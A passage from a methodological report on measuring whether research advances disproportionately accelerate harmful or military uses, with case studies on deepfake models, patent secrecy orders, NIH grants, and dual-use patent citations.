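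The Hugging Face ratio is the least reliable because it depends on 11 models. If one person had uploaded ten more Stable Diffusion deepfakes, the ratio would have fallen from 51 to 27. Removals could also explain part of the ratio. Hugging Face bans content published without the consent of the people it shows and lets users report violations, and the older Stable Diffusion deepfakes had been exposed to reports for longer. The study also excluded models with fewer than 10 downloads in the latest month, which would leave out old deepfakes that people had stopped using.

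### The jump in August 2024

The number of new celebrity models on Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44.3% of new Flux LoRA models on the site were deepfakes. Hawkins and colleagues think Flux made deepfake models much more accessible. The timing is consistent with this, and the counts show that many people chose Flux to make deepfakes.

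The jump does not show how many of these deepfakes would have existed without Flux. Some creators may have switched from Stable Diffusion, and the study does not track Stable Diffusion deepfakes month by month to check whether they declined. Civitai may also have been growing overall, which would raise the number of celebrity models even if their share stayed the same. A disproportion ratio cannot show how many deepfakes Flux added, because it compares existing uses and does not estimate what people would have done without Flux.

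### Changes on the platforms since the study

Repeating the study now would give a very different answer. In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people, citing new regulations in the U.S. and Europe and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. It deleted at least 50,000 of them. Users then moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. They gave the models names like "LORA" and "Test model", so a search by name would miss them. The reporter found them by looking up Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models on a website the uploaders had built, where people can search by old name, old link or file hash.

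Hugging Face removed some deepfake tools after press investigations in 2025, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that many others remained. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found that only 3% of the Hugging Face apps it audited showed any sign of checking the images they produced. A July 2026 letter to the company, posted on the website of the U.S. Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), says that the audit covered nearly 500 apps and that none of them screened users' prompts or images.

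AI Forensics also found that 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual. An analyst would need the same figure for comparable image-editing tools elsewhere to calculate a disproportion ratio. In August 2026 the group tried out software that tests whether an app will produce intimate images of a person. Testing what a model does would catch renamed models that a name search misses, but it would measure their capabilities rather than how people use them.

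### Share and total

Harmful uses can be heavily over-represented among an advance's uses and still be few in number. Suppose one advance has 10,000 uses, of which 2% (200) are harmful, and another has 100 uses, of which 20% (20) are harmful. Against a baseline of 2%, the first has a ratio of 1 and the second a ratio of 10, but the first has ten times as many harmful uses.

Subtracting the expected number of harmful uses from the observed number combines the two measures. At the baseline rate, the first advance would have 200 harmful uses and the second 2, so the excess is 0 for the first and 18 for the second. At Stable Diffusion's rate, Flux would have had about 345 deepfake variants on Civitai, but it had 1,085, an excess of about 740.

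The total number of downloads is more useful for deciding how many moderators a site needs. People had downloaded Flux deepfake models from Civitai 722,000 times and Stable Diffusion deepfake models 759,000 times, so the totals were almost equal. The ratio is more useful for asking whether something about Flux attracted deepfake makers in particular. Neither figure counts the images people made with the models they downloaded.

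### Small counts and many tests

Most advances have far fewer recorded uses than Flux. If 50 patents cite an advance and the baseline military share is 2%, the expected number of military patents is one. Three would give a ratio of 3, but an advance with the baseline share has about an 8% chance of getting three or more. Finding none is also weak evidence, because even if 2% of the patents that will ever cite an advance are military, a batch of 60 has a 30% chance of including none. The interval formula doesn't work when the count is zero, but dividing 3 by the number of uses gives a rough upper limit on the true share. For zero out of 60, that limit is about 5%.

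The number of false positives grows with the number of advances an analyst tests. Screening 500 advances for three kinds of use takes 1,500 tests. If no advance differed from its baseline, about 75 tests would still be significant at the 5% level, and roughly half of those would indicate over-representation. If the screen produced 120 significant results, more than half could be false.

The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each result would then need a p-value (the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if no real one existed) below about 0.00003. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it would miss many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater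 than its rank times 0.05/1,500, and flags that result and all those ranked before it. The threshold for the 30th smallest p-value, for example, is 0.001.

When advances are ranked by ratio, the top places tend to go to those with few uses, because their ratios vary most by chance. One solution is to add the same number of imaginary uses to every advance, divided among kinds of use at the baseline rates, before calculating its ratio. If the baseline is 2% military, the analyst might add 50 imaginary patents, one of them military. An advance with 3 military patents out of 50 then drops from a ratio of 3 to 2, while one with 300 out of 5,000 stays at almost exactly 3. The right number to add depends on how much the true shares vary between advances, which the analyst can estimate from the advances with many uses.

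The analyst can also retest the flagged advances later, using only patents that appeared after the first screen. A real difference will often show up again if there are enough new patents. Of 75 false alarms, only about two would be significant in the same direction a second time.

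## Separating acceleration from use that would have come anyway

Suppose an analyst has found every patent that draws on an advance and labelled each one correctly, and the military share is twice that of comparable advances. The analyst still does not know whether any of the military patents came earlier because of the advance. Without it, their inventors might have used a rival method or worked out the same method themselves a month later. Acceleration is the difference between when a use arrived and when it would have arrived without the advance, and patent records show only the first date.

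Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* when they traced grants from the U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH) to company patents. Counting the patents that cite publicly funded research doesn't distinguish between two possible effects of more public money: companies may invent more, or they may cite public research in place of research they would otherwise have paid for themselves.

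Economists can't observe what would have happened without the advance, so they look for a comparison they can observe. It can be a group that the advance did not reach, a group that got access later, or a second team that made the same discovery.

### Comparing exposed and unexposed groups

Suppose companies file 40 military patents a year in technologies that could use a new detector before it is released, and 70 a year afterward. In matched technologies that have no use for the detector, the number rises from 50 to 65. If the first group would also have gained 15 without the detector, it would have reached 55, so the excess is 15 patents a year. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

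The excess is a number of patents, and acceleration is a length of time. To convert one into the other, the analyst needs to know how fast patenting would have grown anyway. If the exposed technologies were on course to add 10 patents a year, they would have taken another year and a half to get from 55 to 70, so the detector brought military patenting forward by about 1.5 years. With an excess of $E$ patents a year and trend growth of $g$,

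$$A \approx \frac{E}{g}.$$

The same excess would mean three years if the trend were only 5 patents a year.

To measure differential acceleration, the analyst repeats the calculation for civilian patents. Suppose these rise from 400 to 600 a year in the exposed technologies and from 500 to 640 in the matched ones, an excess of 60. If the trend is growth of 60 a year, the acceleration is one year. The detector then accelerated military use by six months more than civilian use, even though it added four times as many civilian patents. If the analyst had subtracted one excess from the other before converting them to time, they would have concluded that the detector favoured civilian use.

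The formula treats the extra patents as ones that would have come later anyway, but some may be for inventions that nobody would have made without the detector. Waiting can help distinguish the two. If the detector only brought patents forward, the excess should disappear once underlying growth levels off and patenting without the detector would have caught up. An excess that persists after that means that some of the inventions are additional.

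This estimate assumes that the two groups would have grown in parallel without the release. An analyst can check whether they grew in parallel before the release, but not whether they would have continued to. The result also depends on whether "parallel" means growing by the same number of patents or by the same percentage. The matched group grew by 15 patents, or 30%. The acceleration is 1.5 years if the exposed group would also have grown by 15 patents, but 1.8 years if it would have grown by 30%, to 52.

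The bigger danger is that researchers tend to build tools for fields that are already growing. If armies had just started buying drones, that would raise both the demand for detectors and the number of military patents, and an analyst would wrongly credit the detector with both increases. The jump in celebrity models after Flux came out is weaker evidence still, because there is no comparison group that was unexposed to Flux. Economists therefore look for cases where something unrelated to a field's prospects changed who could use an advance.

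### Opening access to engineered mice

One such case comes from genetics, where DuPont controlled the patents on two technologies for engineering laboratory mice: Cre-lox, which lets researchers alter a gene in chosen tissues, and Onco, which produces mice prone to cancer. In its licences, DuPont restricted academic use and claimed rights over later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999, it signed agreements with the NIH that geneticists had not expected. The agreements gave academics free licences without those claims, and a non-profit laboratory supplied the mice.

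Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2008), in a draft of *Of Mice and Academics*, tracked citations to 2,223 papers that introduced new mice between 1992 and 1998. The agreements covered 212 of the mice, and the other 2,426 served as the comparison group. After the agreements, papers on the covered mice received 24% more citations a year than the comparison group predicted. The increase was 32% for Cre-lox mice and 21% for Onco mice. Overall, it was 17% up to 2003 and 34.5% in 2004–2006.

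Much of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior authors who had never cited a given paper rose by 28%, and those by authors who had cited it before rose by 11%. Citations with subject keywords new to that paper rose by 26%, while those with familiar keywords did not change significantly. In the version published in 2016, Murray, Aghion and colleagues also conclude that openness brought in new researchers and more varied research. They add that openness did not reduce the creation of new mice, although the main argument for strong patent rights had been that it would.

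The two agreements also affected different kinds of research. Before 1998, many academics could not get Cre-lox mice at all, and the Cre-lox agreement mainly increased citations in basic research journals. Academics could already get Onco mice but needed further licences as they moved towards applications, and after the Onco agreement, the Onco papers gained citations in applied journals too. Each agreement seems to have sped up the work that the earlier restrictions had held back.

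The mouse study has two limits as evidence about acceleration. First, the agreements changed access to mice that already existed, so the study does not estimate what would have happened if nobody had engineered them. It is closer to measuring the effect of releasing a model's weights than the effect of inventing the model. Second, some of the newcomers may have switched from other mice. With more than ten comparison mice for every covered one, switching would hardly change the comparison group's average, so it would barely bias the 24% estimate. But the 24% would then reflect research that moved from one mouse to another, and the total amount of research might not have grown.

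### Secrecy orders

Governments have also closed off access. During the Second World War, the U.S. patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in 25 filed, and lifted most of the orders together at the end of November 1945. Officials picked inventions more important than average, so comparing them with ordinary patents would be misleading, as NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019) explains. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) instead compared secret applications from early in the war, which stayed hidden for years, with later ones that stayed hidden for months. He measured each against public patents of the same age and technology.

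Among firms that were not doing research for the war effort, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. Applications that officials reviewed but left public showed no such pattern, so secrecy explains the difference better than the type of invention officials chose to review. Among firms with wartime research contracts, Gross detected no effect. According to NBER, those firms could sometimes share secret inventions to carry out their contracts.

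The difference came mainly from patents filed three to four years after the secret one. If secrecy had only postponed the follow-on work, the long-hidden patents should have picked up extra citations after their release. Instead, the difference faded, which Gross interprets as a "lost generation" of inventions. Some of those inventions may have been developed from other work and cited that instead, so a study of citations would miss them. The patent office also did not require patents to list earlier work until February 1947, so follow-on patents granted before then do not appear in the citation data.

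Gross could not tell whether secrecy slowed invention as a whole. The technologies with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after the war, and he had no clean comparison group for them.

In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) later studied secrecy in peacetime. They started with 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 whose secrecy orders the government later lifted. Because nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, they studied the earlier patents on which the secret ones had built. They matched these with patents of the same age and class that had exactly the same number of citations up to the year of the secrecy order, but whose follow-on invention had stayed public. The final comparison had 1,313 patents in one group and 3,176 in the other.

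While the orders were in force, an average of about four years, follow-on inventions arrived 40% more slowly in the first group. The shortfall continued after the orders ended. It was similar among companies outside the defence industry, so it is unlikely to come only from defence contractors patenting less. But officials do not choose inventions at random, and two inventions matched on class, date and citation count can differ in whether they lead towards something sensitive. Other inventions along a sensitive line might still be secret and so missing from the count. The sample also excludes every invention that officials considered too dangerous to release. The 40% figure is therefore only a rough estimate of the effect of hiding a particular invention, and is especially unreliable for the most sensitive ones.

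### Lucky grants and lost military money

Azoulay and colleagues used the NIH's grant process to test whether public money produced patents that would not otherwise have existed. Scientific committees score applications, and each NIH institute funds its own in rank order until its budget runs out. An application just above the cutoff is probably about as good as one just below it, so which of them gets funded is largely luck.

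They defined a research area as a disease, a scientific field and a year, such as cancer and cell signalling in 1995. In their example, an area has five applications near the cutoff, each for $2 million. If luck decides which ones are funded, half will succeed on average, bringing the area $5 million. If only two succeed, the area gets $4 million, $1 million less than expected, while an area with three successes gets $1 million more than expected. In the real data, they looked at the 25 applications on either side of each cutoff and asked whether areas with such windfalls later had more patents.

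The design depends on the windfalls being unrelated to how promising an area was. Two checks support this assumption. Among funded grants near the cutoff, a better rank did not predict more publications or patents. An area's windfall in one year also did not predict its funding in the years before or after. It probably would have if reviewers had been favouring a hot topic.

An extra $10 million led to about 2.3 more company patents citing the funded research. It also led to 2.7 more company patents citing research similar to the funded work, whether or not they cited the funded work itself. The second figure matters more because this total would not have risen if public money had only displaced private research. The rise means that the citing patents were mostly additional, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about zero to 5.3. A less strict method, which adjusts for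 differences between areas without using luck, gave 3.6 with a much narrower interval.

Azoulay and colleagues also estimated the effect separately for different kinds of use. The $10 million produced about 1.4 more patents mainly about the disease it was meant for, and 2.2 more mainly about other diseases. The estimates are too uncertain to conclude that the effect on other diseases was larger. But a funder who counted only patents on the intended disease would have missed a large part of the effect. The same would be true of a funder of civilian vision research who counted only civilian patents.

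These estimates are for an average grant near the cutoff. Applications at the top of the ranking are always funded, regardless of this kind of luck, so the design cannot measure what the best research accelerates. The estimates also count patents without dating them, so converting 2.7 patents into months of acceleration would require knowing the trend growth of each research area.

*Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) examines a much larger loss of funding. From 1945 to 1970, the Department of Defense was one of the largest funders of research at American universities. Political pressure then led to cuts of almost two-thirds by the mid-1970s, and the funding never fully recovered. The study compares scientists and technologies that had relied on this money with others that had not. Because politics drove the cuts, they are less likely to have depended on each field's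 scientific promise.

Universities lost scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Young scientists who had military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry, where some became more likely to patent. Fewer PhDs entered the defence industry. In the technologies most exposed to the cuts, defence patents that drew on science increased at first and then declined for a long time.

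Over the long run, the estimated effect of military funding of universities on military technology is positive, but an analyst who stopped after a few years would have concluded that the funding was holding the technology back. One plausible reason is that the scientists who moved to companies turned existing knowledge into patents, while fewer people remained in universities to produce new knowledge. An AI laboratory that hires a university's best researchers could likewise cause a burst of applications followed by a shortage of new ideas. Waiting for the long-run answer makes the comparison less secure, because the analyst has to assume that exposed and unexposed fields would have stayed on similar paths for decades.

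### When two teams make the same discovery

Sometimes other researchers independently produce a substitute for an advance. Scholars have collected examples of such simultaneous discovery for more than a century. INSEAD Knowledge mentions a list of 148 that Ogburn and Thomas published in 1922, which critics called vague about what made two discoveries the same.

Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, automated the search for simultaneous discoveries by looking for pairs of papers that later authors often cite together in the same brackets. Authors who do this probably regard the two papers as having made the same point. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reports that this method found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The paired papers have similar wording and dates, and journals often printed them back to back.

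Bikard compares these pairs to human twins, whom researchers study to separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. Paired papers let researchers hold an idea constant while its surroundings vary. In *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry*, Bikard and Marx used simultaneous discoveries to show that company inventors tend to overlook academic findings made far from where industry does research in the same field. Without the pairs, they could not have ruled out that universities near industry research do different work.

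Pairs can also put a ceiling on acceleration. Suppose one team publishes an advance and another publishes the same thing independently after a gap of $G$. If the first team had never existed, users could have started from the second team's version, $G$ later, and taken just as long to build on it. So for any use $u$,

$$A(u) \le G.$$

If the first publication did not delay any use, it accelerated each use by between zero and the gap $G$, so the differential acceleration between any two uses is at most $G$ in either direction. Calculating this limit does not require finding or labelling any patents. If the gap is a month, the first team's decision to publish can have favoured military over civilian use by at most a month.

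The ceiling depends on users being able to adopt the second version as easily as the first, and the findings of Bikard and Marx give reason to doubt that they always can. If the second team worked far from the industry, companies might have taken years to notice its paper. Access can cause a similar problem in machine learning. If the first team released its weights and the second offered its model only through a website, a civilian developer might hardly notice the difference, while an army that needs to run the model on its own computers would have no substitute. The gap would then be a ceiling only for the civilian use.

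The second team must also have been on course to publish when it did. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The result concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a grid of numbers much as the determinant is. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. The question had been open since the late 1970s.

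The two releases came less than a day apart. If OpenAI would have published on November 23 regardless, Anthropic's release didn't accelerate anything by more than a day. But a company with a finished proof may hold it for weeks to check it and write it up, then release it within hours when a rival publishes. If OpenAI did this, it might have published weeks later without Anthropic's release. The date on which OpenAI's model found its proof would be more informative than the release date, although other people can't use even a finished proof until somebody publishes it.

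Shared inputs limit the inference further, as they did for the two encryption proofs that credited the same AI model. Both companies' models learned from much the same mathematical literature and depended on years of progress in training models to reason, and both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The gap therefore puts no bound on the effect of the AI methods behind both. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for over 40 years without settling it, which is more relevant to judging that effect.

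Known pairs are also a biased sample. They include only discoveries that two teams made at nearly the same time, so the typical gap between the two teams is shorter than the typical wait for a substitute. When no second team has made the discovery, the analyst cannot use the time elapsed so far to estimate the wait, because publication gives other teams a reason to stop looking.

### Applying the designs to machine learning

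All of these designs are harder to use on a machine-learning advance. The first difficulty is finding a comparison group that doesn't use the advance, because the same methods spread to almost every application, and better advances leave fewer non-users. Suppose a training technique adds 20 patents a year to a fully exposed technology, while the matched technology adopts it half as much and gains 10. The measured difference is 10 patents a year, half of the true effect.

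Advances also arrive together, so in the year after a new detector comes out, its users may get a larger dataset, a better training method and faster chips. A before-and-after comparison attributes the combined effect of all these advances on the exposed group to the detector. Controlling for computing power helps only if its effects were distributed across the groups differently from the detector's, but early adopters of new methods are usually also the ones buying faster chips.

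The discovery gap is often hard to measure too. SSD, a rival detector that also uses a single network, appeared about six months after YOLO. The SSD team knew about YOLO and compared their results with it, so SSD might have come later, or looked different, if YOLO had never existed. Six months is therefore not a reliable upper limit on YOLO's acceleration.

Outside shocks rarely affect only one advance. Civitai's ban on models of real people, for instance, applied to variants of Flux and Stable Diffusion on the same day. The withdrawal of the MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC datasets in 2019 is more promising because it affected two specific advances, so researchers could compare face-recognition work that had depended on those datasets with work that had used others. But copies and derivatives stayed online and people kept using them, so the withdrawals only partly reduced access. Any effect on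 later uses would be small and hard to distinguish from chance.

Machine learning does have one advantage over genetics or wartime radar, which is that researchers can rerun some of its history. In an ablation, they train a model again with one component removed and measure how much worse it gets, or how much more computing it needs to do equally well. If an advance cuts the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of $k$, and the computing available to a user grows by a factor of $c$ each year, then without the advance that user would have reached the same performance later by

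$$A = \frac{\ln k}{\ln c} \text{ years.}$$

An advance that halves the computing needed saves six months for a company whose computing grows fourfold each year. It saves about two years for an engineer fitting a detector onto a small drone, where chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year. The advance brings the drone application forward by a year and a half more because the drone's maker had no other quick way to get more computing.

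The size of $k$ can depend on the user. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which innovations produced the gain in a widely used estimate, which holds that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed important innovations from small models one at a time, the losses accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the improvement they could explain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network for processing text, to transformers, whose advantage grew with the amount of computing. An organization training small models therefore gained much less from the same advances than a large laboratory did. Using one figure for everybody would overstate how much the transformer accelerated small users and understate how much it accelerated large ones.

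An ablation removes the advance without replacing it, but if the advance had never been made, researchers would have kept looking for an alternative. The formula therefore tends to overstate acceleration. It also applies only to uses that were held back by inadequate performance. If an army already had a good enough detector but lacked images of tanks, halving the computing required would have brought its system forward by very little.

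The methods fail in different ways, so analysts can use one to correct another. Suppose the before-and-after comparison suggests that a detector accelerated military patents by 1.5 years, but an independent team released an equally good detector four months later, with weights that anyone could download. The 1.5-year estimate probably includes the effects of something else that arrived in the same year. The analyst should report at most four months, unless there is evidence that military users could not have switched to the second detector.

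## What the method has found in military and dual-use research

Studies of military and dual-use research mostly collect and label links, and seldom compare the results with a baseline. Only a few, such as those on secrecy orders and on the withdrawal of military money from universities in the 1970s, estimate what would have happened otherwise. The others show who draws on whose research, but very little about timing.

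### Papers behind patents that officials reviewed

The largest of these studies is *Dual-use research under scrutiny*, which Seokbeom Kwon of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology published in Science in June 2026. According to Nature's *Science with military applications is cited more than civilian-only research*, Kwon examined about 600,000 papers from 1981 to 2005 that at least two U.S. patents had cited. He classified a paper as dual-use if the patent office had flagged a citing patent for a security review by federal authorities. He compared these papers with civilian ones, whose citing patents had no flags.

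A branch of the patent office screens every application except those for plants and decides whether the applicant may file abroad and whether the invention must stay secret, according to IPWatchdog's *Export Control Issues in U.S. Patent Prosecution* (2024). A flag therefore means that an application stood out in a routine check.

Kwon found that 14% of papers with at least two patent citations, or about 84,000, were dual-use, and that other papers cited these more than they cited civilian ones. Most papers have no patent citations, so the 14% figure does not apply to science as a whole.

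About 0.2% of the papers had two flagged patents, which is surprisingly few. If every paper had exactly two citing patents and the flags fell at random, about 0.5% would have two flagged patents. The expected share should be higher still, because many papers have more than two citing patents and because several sensitive patents will tend to cite a paper on a topic like radar. The 0.2% may therefore count only papers with no unflagged patents, which would make them closer to purely military research.

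Two biosecurity researchers told Nature that the definition is too broad. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan thinks the study might be "vastly overestimating" the amount of dual-use research, because nobody outside the government knows what concern led to each flag. David Gillum of Arizona State University points out that U.S. policy uses the much narrower category of dual use research of concern. He worries that people will confuse ordinary scientific progress with the small part of it that poses serious biosecurity risks.

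Kwon replied that his papers are only a small subset of dual-use research, since scientists may never publish the most sensitive discoveries. He had wanted to identify research on matters sensitive to national security.

Imperiale's objection about precision and Kwon's reply about recall could both be right, because a study can miss most dual-use research and still wrongly label many papers as dual-use. Reading 300 randomly chosen flagged patents would show, to within about six percentage points, what share describe a military or harmful use. Checking what each patent cites the paper for would also help. A patent on a missile's guidance system might cite a paper on lens coatings, and the flag would then reveal little about the paper.

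### Whether dual-use papers are really more influential

The any-link rule is more likely to label papers with more citing patents, which is a problem for both Kwon's finding about citations and the computer-vision study by Kalluri and colleagues. If every patent had a 3% chance of being flagged, regardless of what it cites, the rule would label 6% of papers with two citing patents and 46% of those with twenty.

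Papers that are often cited by other papers also tend to be cited by more patents. Ke found an 18% overlap between the biomedical papers most cited by patents and those most cited by other papers, which is small but 18 times what chance would produce. Dual-use papers could therefore have more citations than civilian ones even if officials had flagged patents as dual-use at random.

Unless Kwon controlled for the number of patents citing each paper, or examined the same number of patents for every paper, the result may mean only that influential research collects more kinds of use, including sensitive ones. Nature's account of the study mentions no control for the number of patents. The remedy is to compare dual-use and civilian papers from the same field and year that have the same number of citing patents.

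### The limits of oversight by one country

Kwon also found that U.S. federal agencies produced or supported 41% of the dual-use papers in the early 1980s but only 22% by 2005. Over the same period, the share with authors at institutions outside the U.S. or with international funding rose from 35% to 54%. Kwon concludes that dual-use research increasingly falls outside the U.S. government's regulatory reach.

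This argument is stronger than the one about citations. American rules on dual-use research work largely through conditions on federal funding, and by 2005 nearly four-fifths of the papers had none. Congress could extend the rules to privately funded laboratories in the U.S., but not to foreign ones. The data probably understate the foreign share, since research that contributed only to Chinese or Russian weapons would rarely appear in U.S. patents.

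Science as a whole became more international in those years, so the trend does not show that dual-use research in particular moved abroad. Only the same percentages for the civilian papers would show whether dual-use research moved abroad faster than civilian research. The papers also predate deep learning, so Kwon's percentages cannot be applied to current AI research.

### From military inventions to civilian ones

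Other researchers start with military inventions and ask which ones civilians later built on. In *Dual use inventions*, Caviggioli, De Marco and colleagues (2022) collected 63,615 military inventions from patent applications filed between 2002 and 2012 in the U.S., Europe, Japan, South Korea and a few other countries. They left out China's patent office because identifying Chinese military companies would have added too much noise.

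The team counted an invention as military if it met any of three criteria: a military patent class, a military owner or military keywords. The owners were armed forces, defence agencies and 178 firms, chosen mainly because they earned at least half their revenue from weapons. Ownership alone identified 43% of the inventions, patent classes alone 27% and keywords alone 5%, while the remaining quarter met more than one criterion. Using only patent classes would therefore have missed nearly half of them. The team also read a random sample of 200 and found none that it considered civilian, so the true share of civilian inventions is probably below 1.5% (3 divided by the sample size).

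An invention counted as dual-use if at least one later civilian patent cited it, and 42% of the inventions qualified. For example, an Amazon drone patent cites inventions by Lockheed and Northrop Grumman, and a Tesla patent for a car battery shield draws on inventions for armoured vehicles.

The 42% is weaker evidence of a strong flow from military to civilian technology than it looks, because military inventors cite one another far more than chance would predict, much as computer-vision researchers do. Patents of some kind cited 61% of the inventions, and civilian patents cited 42%. Civilian patents greatly outnumber military ones, so if inventors cited at random, almost all the cited inventions would have a civilian citation. Instead, about a third had only military ones.

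The share varied widely by technology and country. It was 26.3% in the category that includes weapons and ammunition, 56.6% in medical technology and 64.1% in electrical engineering. It was 64.7% for inventions first filed in the U.S. and 5% for those first filed in Russia. Some of the gap between the two countries could come from the U.S. duty to disclose relevant documents.

Caviggioli and colleagues also used an any-link rule, which gave heavily cited inventions more chances to qualify. But they repeated the analysis with only inventions that had exactly one citation, which removed that advantage, and the main results held. Kwon's comparison needs the same kind of check.

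The study comes closer to measuring timing than most others. Among inventions with citations, the first military citation came an average of 1,294 days after the original filing and the first civilian one after 1,309 days, a difference of only 15 days. The gap was much larger in some fields. Military inventors were 402 days faster in the category that includes weapons, while civilians were 531 days faster in biotechnology.

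These are gaps between two dates in the actual world, so they do not measure differential acceleration. Civilians could take up a new sensor more slowly than military inventors and still have their work sped up more by it, if the military inventors had a substitute readily available and civilians did not.

### Papers that the military paid for

Whitehair and Johnson (2026), in *Evaluating Defense Basic Research Portfolios Through Patent-Paper Linkages*, started with papers instead of inventions. They took papers from 2010 to 2015 that acknowledged funding from one of four U.S. defence agencies and used Marx and Fuegi's data to find the patents that cited them. They then checked which patents belonged to companies that held a direct Department of Defense contract in those years.

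| Funder | Patent citations | Citations by defence contractors | Contractors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Office of Scientific Research | 4,463 | 1,130 | 25% |
| Army Research Office | 3,376 | 929 | 28% |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | 6,847 | 1,851 | 27% |
| Office of Naval Research | 4,731 | 1,217 | 26% |

DARPA's papers received the most patent citations, in total and per paper. The contractors' share hardly differed between agencies, with the highest about 1.09 times the lowest (95% interval 1.01 to 1.17). The true interval is wider because some companies own many of the patents. Whitehair and Johnson conclude that a fairly stable proportion of the knowledge in defence-funded research is relevant to the defence industry.

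Contractors own a similar share of the citing patents for each agency, 25% to 28%, but without a comparison group, these figures do not show that the agencies' research is especially relevant to defence. Contractors might also own a quarter of the patents that cite physics and engineering papers funded by the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency. The disproportion ratio would then be about 1, and the shares would reflect only how many patents contractors own. Adding civilian-funded papers from the same fields and years, which the same data sources could supply, would show whether this is the case.

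The contractor label is also loose. A company that sells the Pentagon office software counts as a contractor, and all its patents count as contractor patents, whatever the inventions are for. A subcontractor that makes missile parts but has no direct contract does not count. The study can therefore support the claim that defence contractors make about a quarter of the patent citations to these papers, but not that a quarter of the citations are for military purposes. Whitehair and Johnson present the numbers as evidence of diffusion, not of cause and effect.

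The list of papers is also incomplete because it comes from funding records in OpenAlex. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, calls these records "fairly limited" in *A Quantitative Assessment of Department of Defense ST Publication Collaborations*. University researchers do not always acknowledge military funding, and OpenAlex does not record every acknowledgment. These gaps would lower the citation count, but they would distort the contractors' share only if contractors were more or less likely to cite the missing papers.

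### Counting topics and authors

CSET avoided the funding records by counting papers with authors at Defense Department organizations or affiliated research centres. In a set of 100,158 such papers, about 31% also had a co-author from outside the department, usually from a university. In a larger set of 136,000, China was among the five most frequent foreign partners, although collaboration with it has declined since 2019.

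Co-authorship shows that people worked together, but not that either side later used the result. It could still reveal influence that patent citations miss. Roach and Cohen found that joint projects and contract research influenced companies without increasing the number of citations in their patents. If the same is true of military laboratories, a university group that often writes papers with the Naval Research Laboratory may contribute much more to military technology than its patent citations suggest.

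The surveillance study by Acharya and colleagues, also from CSET, counted papers by topic. China's share of the world's research on visual surveillance rose from 36% in 2015 to 42% in 2019. China leads mainly because its researchers write so many computer-vision papers of every kind. About 6% of those papers were on surveillance tasks, only slightly above the worldwide figure of 5.5%, a ratio of 1.1.

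Other regions differed more from the average than China did. In 2019, surveillance tasks appeared in 4% of vision papers from the U.S. and the European Union and in 7% to 8% of those from India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. China did stand out in one task, producing 56% of the papers from 2015 to 2019 on re-identifying a person in different footage. The study covered only papers in English, so it probably undercounts Chinese research.

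These figures measure what researchers chose to work on. To find out which advances surveillance companies used, somebody would have to trace the papers into patents, code and products.

### Contested papers in biology

In 2011, separate teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the U.S. reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A U.S. government advisory board recommended leaving key details of the methods out of the papers. It reversed its position after the teams revised the papers, and both appeared in 2012.

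No citation study of the H5N1 papers or other contested biology papers measures misuse. Researchers can easily count the papers that cite this work, but most will be about vaccines, flu surveillance and whether journals should have published it. Somebody building a biological weapon has no reason to publish or cite sources, and a government with a secret programme has strong reasons not to.

For the same reason, finding no misuse in the citation record is weak evidence that none occurred. If each misuse had a 1% chance of leaving a public trace and ten groups had misused a paper, there would still be a 90% chance of finding no sign of any of them.

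Some researchers instead examine the content of papers, as Sharma and colleagues did with biology preprints, but this cannot show how anyone has used the papers. Keyword searches can also give a wrong impression of the content. For example, "gain of function" is a common name for experiments that make a virus more dangerous, but searching for it mostly returns papers about mutations in human genes that involve no microbe.

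The H5N1 case offers some evidence about acceleration because the two papers came out about seven weeks apart. Without Kawaoka's paper, readers could still have learned from Fouchier's seven weeks later that a few mutations were enough, so Kawaoka's paper accelerated any use of that finding by at most seven weeks. This limit is less reliable for the methods, because the teams altered different viruses in different ways and the dispute over publication had delayed both papers.

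The limit also applies only to one paper at a time. The board had to advise on both papers, and if neither had been published, the wait for a third team to make the same discovery could have been much longer. Two near-simultaneous discoveries can be good evidence that one team's decision to publish hardly matters, but they are almost no evidence of what would happen if neither team published.

### Military use of open AI models

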